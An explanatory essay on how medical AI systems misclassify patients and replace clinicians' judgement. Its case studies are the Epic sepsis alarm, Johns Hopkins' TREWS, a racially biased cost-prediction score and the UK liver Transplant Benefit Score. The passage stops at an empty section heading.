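# Misclassification by Medical AI and the Replacement of Clinicians' Judgement

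## What a wrong classification is and what a clinician's judgement adds

Medical AI systems use data about a patient (vital signs, a scan, an insurance record, typed answers to questions) to classify the patient as sick or well, urgent or able to wait, eligible for a treatment or not. Some are large neural networks, and others are statistical formulas with a few inputs. Hospitals, insurers and screening programmes have adopted them partly because clinicians are scarce and partly because clinicians also misclassify patients.

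Critics raise three ethical worries about such systems. The first is misclassification, where the system puts a patient in the wrong class, such as "no sepsis" for a patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second is substitution, where the output takes effect without a clinician forming their own judgement, even if a clinician signs it. A clinician who had looked might have noticed the mistake. The third is the lack of rules, set before use, on how much error is tolerable, who may override the system, who must be told about it and who is liable. These worries compound because a misclassification does the most harm when no clinician checks the output and nobody has been assigned to check it.

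Doctors hold some of these worries more widely than others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, surveyed 600 physicians in China in the summer of 2024. The sample was not random, because physicians passed the questionnaire on to colleagues. About half (51%) agreed that AI diagnostic errors delay treatment, and 76% agreed that an AI misdiagnosis leaves accountability unclear. Only 28.5% agreed that AI taking over clinical roles causes anxiety, though 41% saw a threat to their job security. A doctor's fear of losing work differs from the ethical worry about substitution, which concerns the patient and would remain even if every doctor kept their job.

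### Counting the errors

A system can miss a case, which is a false negative, or raise a false alarm, which is a false positive. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system leaves unflagged. Both are calculated for people whose true condition is known, but a clinician looking at a flag doesn't yet know whether the patient has the condition. The clinician needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have it.

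The two ways of counting give very different results when a condition is rare. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system catches 90 of the 100 ill people and raises 990 false alarms, so only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags are ill, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. In a population of the same size in which 10% are ill, the same system catches 900 ill people and raises 900 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 50%. A hospital that knows only the sensitivity and specificity therefore cannot tell how likely a flagged patient is to be ill.

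Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is an even worse guide. In the example it is 90%, but a system that flagged nobody would score 99% while missing all 100 ill people. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, though they are seldom equally serious. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same problem in the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis depends on counting plasma cells, which may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a bone marrow smear, so a model can score well on the more abundant cells while failing on the plasma cells.

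Gitau also raises the difficulty that a classification can be counted as wrong only if there is a right one. Experienced specialists disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell. When developers settle the training labels by majority vote, the labels don't record that disagreement, and a model that gives one class 52% and the other 48% commonly reports only the first. Misclassification still isn't a matter of opinion, since a model that misses sepsis in a patient who has it is wrong. But error rates for conditions with unclear boundaries are less precise than they look.

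### Choosing the threshold

Most of these systems produce a score or a probability, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which the system flags the patient. A lower threshold catches more sick people but also raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a sick patient compared with flagging a healthy one.

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, C_FN the cost of a missed case and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, where "cost" covers any harm and not only money. Leaving the patient unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is the better choice when the cost of leaving the patient alone is the larger of the two, which rearranges to:

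p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) trace this kind of threshold to a 1975 medical analysis by Pauker and Kassirer.

No dataset records how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless operation, though nobody disputes how to calculate a decision threshold once that ratio is chosen. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Choosing 5% means counting a missed malignancy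 as 19 times as bad as unneeded advanced surgery, while choosing 40% means counting it as 1.5 times as bad. A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would get advanced surgery under the 5% threshold and conservative surgery under the 40% threshold, without anyone having made a factual error.

Patients also differ in the threshold they would choose. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, treat the threshold as a statement of preference: a younger man with children at school may want a prostate biopsy at a risk where an older man, wary of the procedure, would prefer monitoring. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* reports results for two thresholds in about 260 men. Compared with a fixed rule based on a blood marker, a statistical model with a 25% threshold spared 44 men a biopsy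 and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30%, it spared 65 men and missed six more cancers. Whoever sets the threshold makes an ethical judgement about whether sparing 21 more men a biopsy is worth missing six more cancers.

People who choose a classification threshold often weigh one kind of error against the other without noticing. Dominitz and Manski searched the literature and concluded that thresholds in practice generally do not come from the formula that derives them from how bad each error is. Many classifiers use 50% by convention. American guidance on breast cancer recommends preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk exceeds 1.7%, and Dominitz and Manski could find no stated rationale for the figure, or for applying it to women of every age and state of health. Under the formula, a 1.7% threshold means that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about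 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. That ratio may be right, but patients can hardly contest it if nobody has written it down. By contrast, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, a 2026 study of whether to offer donated kidneys in or out of the usual order, fixes in advance seven ratios for how bad one error is relative to the other. The resulting thresholds run from 91% down to 10%, so a reader who rejects one weighting can look at another.

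The formula also needs trustworthy probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a case in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. An overconfident model estimates a true risk of 40% as 23%, which is below the threshold, so the patient isn't flagged even though the ethical choice of how to weigh the two errors was sound.

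### What a clinician can add

So far the system has had two options, to flag a patient or not. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds a third, manual review with a fixed penalty per patient, and shows that the system then clears patients with the lowest scores, flags those with the highest and leaves the rest to a person. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 19 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. The system would clear everyone below 2.6%, flag everyone above 50% and send the rest to a clinician. If the penalty for a review were 0.95 or more, the system would send no one to a clinician.

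That result assumes that the reviewer never errs. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, examined the records of 347 patients on internal medicine wards at five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients (15%), with harm in 43 of those. The two reviewers judged the cases in hindsight, and when working separately they agreed on an error in only 18 patients and disagreed about 48. For American emergency departments, *Framing diagnostic error* repeats an estimate of 5.7% of visits, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* cautions that the federal report on the subject extrapolates from four small studies outside the United States. These figures show that clinicians cannot be treated as error-free, but none is a sensitivity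 or a specificity, so they cannot show whether a particular system would have done better.

Most obviously, a clinician's judgement can add facts that are missing from the data, such as how the patient looks or what a relative mentions in the corridor. But doctors do not always make good use of information that software often lacks. In the Swiss records, they failed to act, or were slow to act, on a critical finding from the physical examination in 30 of the 52 patients.

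A clinician can also take the patient's values into account. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) note that a predicted 20% risk of dying in surgery is not enough to decide whether to operate. The decision also depends on the risk of not operating, the alternatives and what the patient would accept. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) uses the term "machine paternalism" for systems that build in someone else's values rather than the patient's, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by length of life, not quality of life.

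A threshold that works well on average can be wrong for a patient unlike those on whom the developers tested the system. A clinician can notice the mismatch and explain why the threshold should not apply. A clinician can also answer for the result. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* ties responsibility to control over an outcome and the ability to foresee it. Some philosophers therefore fear a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable because no one controlled the output or could foresee it.

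A clinician can add all of these. Whether a particular clinician does so at the end of a shift, with 1,080 flags to get through, is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on where in the process the clinician is involved.

### Degrees of substitution

Substitution comes in degrees.

| Degree | What happens | Where a clinician judges the case |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system shows a score or recommendation and a clinician decides | Before the decision, usually with the output in view |
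| Second reader | Clinician and system each assess the case, and disagreement prompts another look | Before the decision, and independently if the clinician reads first |
| Sorting of cases | The system determines which cases a clinician sees, or how soon | Only in the cases that reach the clinician |
| Decision with later review | The output takes effect and a clinician checks some or all cases afterwards | After the fact |
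| Decision alone | The output takes effect and no clinician checks the individual case | Nowhere |

An autonomous system is one whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing it first, which covers the bottom two rows. Sorting is harder to place because it works like advice for a patient whose case goes to the top of the queue, but autonomously for a patient whose case nobody opens.

A product's official place in the table can mislead. Leivaditis and colleagues distinguish decision support, which leaves the clinician's own assessment and options substantially unchanged, from "effective decision influence". A formally advisory output has that influence when it shapes which options the clinician considers, when clinicians routinely defer to it, or when the institution makes disagreement difficult. In their strongest example, a risk score becomes an unstated veto because clinicians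 treat "high risk" as "not a candidate", and nobody argues that this patient should go without surgery. They would match scrutiny to a system's actual influence, whatever its label. This seems right, though it is harder to administer, since a regulator can read a label but would have to observe a ward to measure influence.

The 10,000-person example shows how a system's advice can decide a case without anyone intending it to. The system raises 11 false alarms for each correct flag, so a clinician who dismissed every flag unread would be right 11 times out of 12, and the records would still show human review throughout. The system produced no alert for the ten ill people it missed, so there was nothing for a clinician to override. Automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it) and deskilling (the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on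 a system) can weaken clinicians' review further.

Human oversight therefore has to mean more than a name on a form. It is a person's duty and practical ability to check, override or stop the system. Research has been slow to take it up, at least for AI agents, systems that carry out several steps by themselves. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* reviewed 58 sources and found safety and reliability discussed in 41, accountability in 22 and human oversight in four. (These counts measure attention, not how often each problem occurs.)

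### Two ways for rules to be missing

The complaint that medical AI has "no predefined ethical rules" can mean that nobody built ethical rules into the system, or that nobody set any for its use.

Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Even a threshold left at a default of 50% treats the two as equally bad. The complaint about the system itself is therefore usually false if taken literally. The fair version is that nobody chose this weighting deliberately, gave reasons for it and showed it to the people it affects.

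Rules for use are a separate matter. They cover who may override the output, who tells the patient, who reviews the errors and who pays for the harm. Such rules are often missing. In the Chinese survey by Zhang and colleagues, 16.8% of physicians said their hospital had a standard ethics review procedure for medical AI, 37.5% said it had none and 45.7% did not know.

Justifying a system's threshold and deciding when staff may override its alerts are separate problems. A developer can publish a careful argument for a 5% threshold and sell the system to a hospital where no nurse knows whether she may ignore an alert. Another hospital can have a thorough override policy for a system whose threshold no one on the staff can explain.

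## A hospital alarm for sepsis

Sepsis damages the organs, and staff can easily overlook it because its early signs, such as fever and confusion, are common among hospital patients who don't have it. About 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year and up to 270,000 of them die, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a 2026 survey of trainee doctors. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, so even a few hours' warning is valuable. The survey cites a rise in mortality of about 8% for each hour of delay, while Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite 4% in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

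Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals, released an alarm for sepsis, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. It built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the record, including antibiotic treatment, a fixed weight and combines the items into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and an operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

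### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. They counted 2,552 cases of sepsis, each of which either met federal surveillance criteria or had a sepsis diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another.

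Per 1,000 hospitalisations, 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44, a sensitivity of 33%. It also flagged 159 patients who did not have sepsis, so staff received alerts about 181 patients, of whom 12% had the condition.

Epic's documents gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

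Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and clinically irrelevant. Epic itself also reported many false alarms. A company report that Aquino describes in the magazine *CAP Today* gives a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4, or about five false alarms for each true one.

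An alert matters to a patient if it brings treatment sooner. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. That is about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations, or one for every 38 alerts. Healthcare Innovation reported that clinicians still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. The other 40%, about 18 per 1,000 hospitalisations, got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. Missed cases do harm in this group, either because a better alarm would have helped or because staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance. The study could not separate these two causes.

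Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas. Cull and colleagues (2023), however, reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts were introduced. Dutta and colleagues are wary of that result because the study relied on billing codes, and because staff who look harder for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

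### A score that follows the doctors

A model can also look accurate because it picks up what clinicians already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the first Epic model's accuracy on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
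|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record and the model's score rises. The alarm goes off at 10:30, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 10:55. An evaluation that accepts any alert before 10:55 credits the model with 25 minutes' warning, even though the doctor has suspected sepsis since ten. Researchers call this label leakage. In 85% of sepsis cases at Michigan, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

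Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used data such as vital signs and age but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, between the second and third measurements. The record holds less information early in a stay, so any model will be less accurate then. But the AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect of a score that relies on clinicians' orders.

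Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, counts an infection only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked isn't counted among an alarm's misses. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge this limit in their own data. Sepsis-3 onset may also come too late to be a useful target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. An alert two hours before onset would therefore come five hours after the average time they would have started treatment.

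### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, is the usual counter-example. It continuously monitors the patient's record and prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes this collaboration as a major reason for the system's better results. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a pop-up at one community hospital that appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Such rules often cause false alarms because many patients meet these criteria during an ordinary stay.

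Adams and colleagues studied TREWS at five hospitals that monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before antibiotics began. Physician's Weekly reported that in-hospital mortality, after adjustment, was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative difference of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

Researchers did not randomly assign these patients to fast or slow confirmation. A clinician may confirm quickly because the ward is quiet or the team is good, and either could improve survival without the alarm's help. Statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that the researchers measured. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result compares prompt with slow responses and cannot show how the same hospitals would have done without TREWS. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects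 Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats a Johns Hopkins claim that the tool has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. If that claim is based on the 18.7% figure, it presents an association as an effect of the tool.

The wider evidence shows similar results and has similar gaps. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts. A review of machine-learning alerts, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of 11 studies looked at real-world outcomes. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that alerts speed up treatment, but does not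 yet show that they reduce deaths.

Bayesian Health, whose founder led the original research, now sells a commercial successor to TREWS. In May 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product, the first such clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor (Bayesian Health, 2026). The public evidence that it saves lives still comes largely from the comparison by Adams and colleagues.

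### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it, and it performed better than the first version at all four. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with between 7% and 14% for the first version.

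Those figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, tested the revised model without showing clinicians its scores before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters. They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test for leakage. Discarding scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3. Doctors also often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis, and discarding scores from after the first lactate test cut the AUC to 0.75, still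 well above the 0.47 in Kamran and colleagues' test. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. The lactate result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, since lactate was the first relevant order in nearly half of the Michigan cases.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the revised model, without local retraining, at three hospitals around Boston. The single-system results, rounded and given per 1,000 encounters, compare as follows:

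| Study | Version and threshold | Sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First, 6 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Revised and retrained, 9 | 29 | 24 | 5 | 188 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Revised, not retrained, 25 | 33 | 20 | 12 | 120 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies differ in their patients (two thirds of those in Dutta and colleagues' study went home from the emergency department) and in their definitions of sepsis. Still, the improvement is mostly in missed cases. In every row, at least five out of six alerts are false.

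### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

The table counts each hospital stay once, but nurses see each alert separately. When Tuttle and colleagues tested how well each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

People who hear so many false alarms stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to workload as to the model. An emergency physician told Scientific American that clinicians were switching off older sepsis alerts without acknowledging them.

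Alert fatigue complicates the choice of threshold. The usual formula treats the harm from each false alarm as fixed, but each one also makes staff a little more likely to ignore the next true alert. If a model flagged 60% of sepsis cases and staff responded to 13% of alerts, regardless of which were true, they would respond to alerts for about 8% of sepsis cases. Lowering the threshold can therefore flag more cases but reduce the number that staff respond to.

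Silencing repeat alerts for some hours, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend, may make the alarm less accurate. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, an eight-hour silence lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that when a patient sets off a false alarm and later develops sepsis, the silence blocks the correct alert. The simulation can't account for a nurse who keeps an eye on the patient after the first alert, so the real loss of accuracy may be smaller, but a hospital that silences repeat alerts should measure it.

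### Who could have asked for a test

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the first Epic model when Wong and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation. The second model was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, before the first external study of it across several health systems appeared in February 2026.

Hospitals could have insisted on testing the alarm before using it. Mass General Brigham's silent run took under six months and exposed no patient to an untested alarm. Local testing matters because results at one hospital may not hold at another. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. But a silent run needs analysts, and a small hospital may have none. This is a good reason to give the vendor the first duty to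 test, since it has the model and the customers and could publish independent results before selling widely.

Regulators could have required it too. In 2021 Singh called for more oversight and for open models that outsiders can check and hospitals can turn off. Bayesian Health says continuous sepsis monitors have "historically sat outside FDA oversight", though it has an interest in saying so because it has the only cleared product. Medicare, the federal insurer, has leverage because it pays hospitals. It already measures how promptly they treat sepsis, which rewards early action but doesn't require that the alarm prompting it works. In September 2026 Bayesian Health announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for its device, so clearance can now lead to extra payment. Nothing comparable has pushed hospitals to stop using Epic's original model, which more than 100 health care organisations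 were still using in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

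## Scores that rank patients for scarce care

The Epic alarm missed patients because it predicted sepsis poorly. A score that predicts well can still misclassify patients if its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. The thing a system predicts, called its target variable, often stands in for something harder to measure. The choice of target matters most when care is scarce, because a patient the score ranks too low loses a place to someone else.

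This has happened, or critics say it has, with two widely used scores. An American score predicted patients' medical costs and was used to select patients for extra care. A British score predicts how much longer each patient would live with a liver transplant than without one, and is used to decide who is offered a donated liver.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as closer attention from nurses. Places are limited, so many organisations use a commercial score to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these scores at a large teaching hospital. Slides about the study hosted by SCAN Health Plan estimate that organisations applied the score to 70 million Americans a year.

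The programmes were meant to find people who were going to get sick. The developer measured this by future health care costs, which insurers already record and which rise with illness. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. One reason is unequal access to care, since a patient who can't get an appointment doesn't generate a bill. The model learned this pattern from past records and correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients. The hospital then treated a low predicted cost as a low need for help.

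Suppose two patients both have diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure. One sees three specialists and costs $20,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $14,000. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $17,000, only the first patient gets in, even if both predictions are exactly right. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but that doesn't prevent this.

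The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (an average of 4.8 versus 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

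Obermeyer and colleagues used a measure the developer had not, patients' actual health, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both races. The developer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers to make the score predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

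A programme meant only to save money might reasonably rank patients by predicted cost, though it would do better to predict the costs that extra care could avoid. Recorded illness is also an imperfect target, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on file. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also looking at signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure. By these measures too, Black patients were sicker at equal scores.

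The study used records from 2013 to 2015, so its figures apply to an old version of one product and are weak evidence about the products hospitals buy now. The clearest change since then is a rule the US government issued in 2024 on discrimination through such tools.

### Errors that fall unevenly on groups

In effect, the cost score was less sensitive to serious illness in Black patients than in White patients. A single sensitivity figure for all patients can hide such a difference. If a score flags 80 of the 100 sickest patients in one group and 40 of the 100 sickest in another, its overall sensitivity is 60%, which is wrong for both groups.

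If a hospital insists on equal error rates for two groups, a flag will be right more often in the group where the illness is more common. In the earlier screening example, a flag was right 8% of the time where the illness was rare and half the time where it was more common. To make flags equally reliable in both groups, the hospital would have to accept different error rates. Only a perfect predictor avoids this conflict, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more for the care in question.

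The developer of the cost score can't use this dilemma as a defence. Changing the target removed most of the gap at equal scores, so the gap was mainly a result of predicting the wrong thing. Because the programme has a fixed number of places, each sicker patient who gets in still displaces a healthier one, but the programme is meant for the sickest patients.

### A formula for offering livers

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score is a formula that statisticians fit to the records of past patients and update by hand. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced it in March 2018 as part of the National Liver Offering Scheme.

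Before then, the service offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and doctors at each centre chose among their own patients, broadly by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on which centre they attended and who else was on its list. Under the new scheme, patients who will die very soon without a transplant still come first. For most other adults, software compares everyone on the national list and offers the liver to a named patient. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

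The score is the difference between two predictions:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The service could have chosen another target. Ranking by need gives the liver to whoever would die soonest without it, even if the operation would gain them little time. Ranking by utility gives it to whoever would live longest afterwards, even if they could safely wait. Ranking by benefit considers both how long patients would live without the transplant and how long they would live after it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared all three with the old centre-based system. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised years of life across the whole list. Other countries have chosen differently, such as Australia, which has traditionally used a score that measures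 only urgency.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme aims to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme applies only to livers from donors whose brains have died while machines kept their circulation going. Transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

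### What a five-year horizon leaves out

The formula counts survival only over the first five years. *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups including PSC Support, explains that longer-term data were lacking when the service designed the scheme. It argues that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. PSC Support represents patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties and thirties.

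A simplified example with invented figures shows how much the horizon can matter.

| Patient | Years with a transplant | Years without | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain 16 more years than the older one from the same liver. But the five-year formula counts both as living five years after surgery. It therefore calculates a gain of two years for the younger patient (five minus three) and four years for the older (five minus one), so the older patient gets the liver.

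Real predictions are probabilities, not fixed lifespans, but the same thing happens. Most recipients are likely to be alive five years after the operation, so the first half of the formula gives them similar values. Differences in the score come largely from how soon each patient would die without a transplant. A score meant to maximise benefit therefore works much like a ranking by need, and patients who are predicted to survive the wait rank lower.

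Attia and colleagues modelled the effect of age in 2024 and concluded, in a passage that PSC Support quotes, that the formula predicts more benefit as patients get older. Some older patients whose disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list would outscore many younger patients with severe disease. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they become.

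The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients also widened. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. After the scheme began, the gap was 156 days, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives.

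There is evidence for that reply. Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, fewer patients died waiting and survival from the day of listing improved. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. If younger patients wait longer because they are more likely to survive the wait, that doesn't by itself show the score is unfair.

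Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The share has ranged from 6% to 12% since, so it has not been consistently lower. These figures don't isolate the effect of the score, because they are simple before-and-after comparisons and the later period includes the pandemic. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

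The score measures benefit by survival, so it also leaves out relief from what patients suffer while they wait. In testimonies published by PSC Support, one patient who had a transplant at 39 described waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had made plans to end their life. The scheme partly allows for such suffering by randomly assigning about a tenth of the livers that reach the main list to patients with "variant syndromes", conditions whose burden the usual survival measures capture badly, such as unbearable itching.

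The critics' best argument is that a scheme whose stated aim is to gain the most years of life should not ignore every year after the fifth. But a longer horizon would move livers back towards younger patients, and some older patients who would have lived under the present formula would die. More data cannot settle whether 27 more years for one person should outweigh 11 for another who will die sooner. One can reasonably hold that everyone's next five years matter equally and that the young have no special claim. If that is the reason for the five-year limit, the service should defend it as an ethical rule, not as a consequence of missing data.

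### Revising the score

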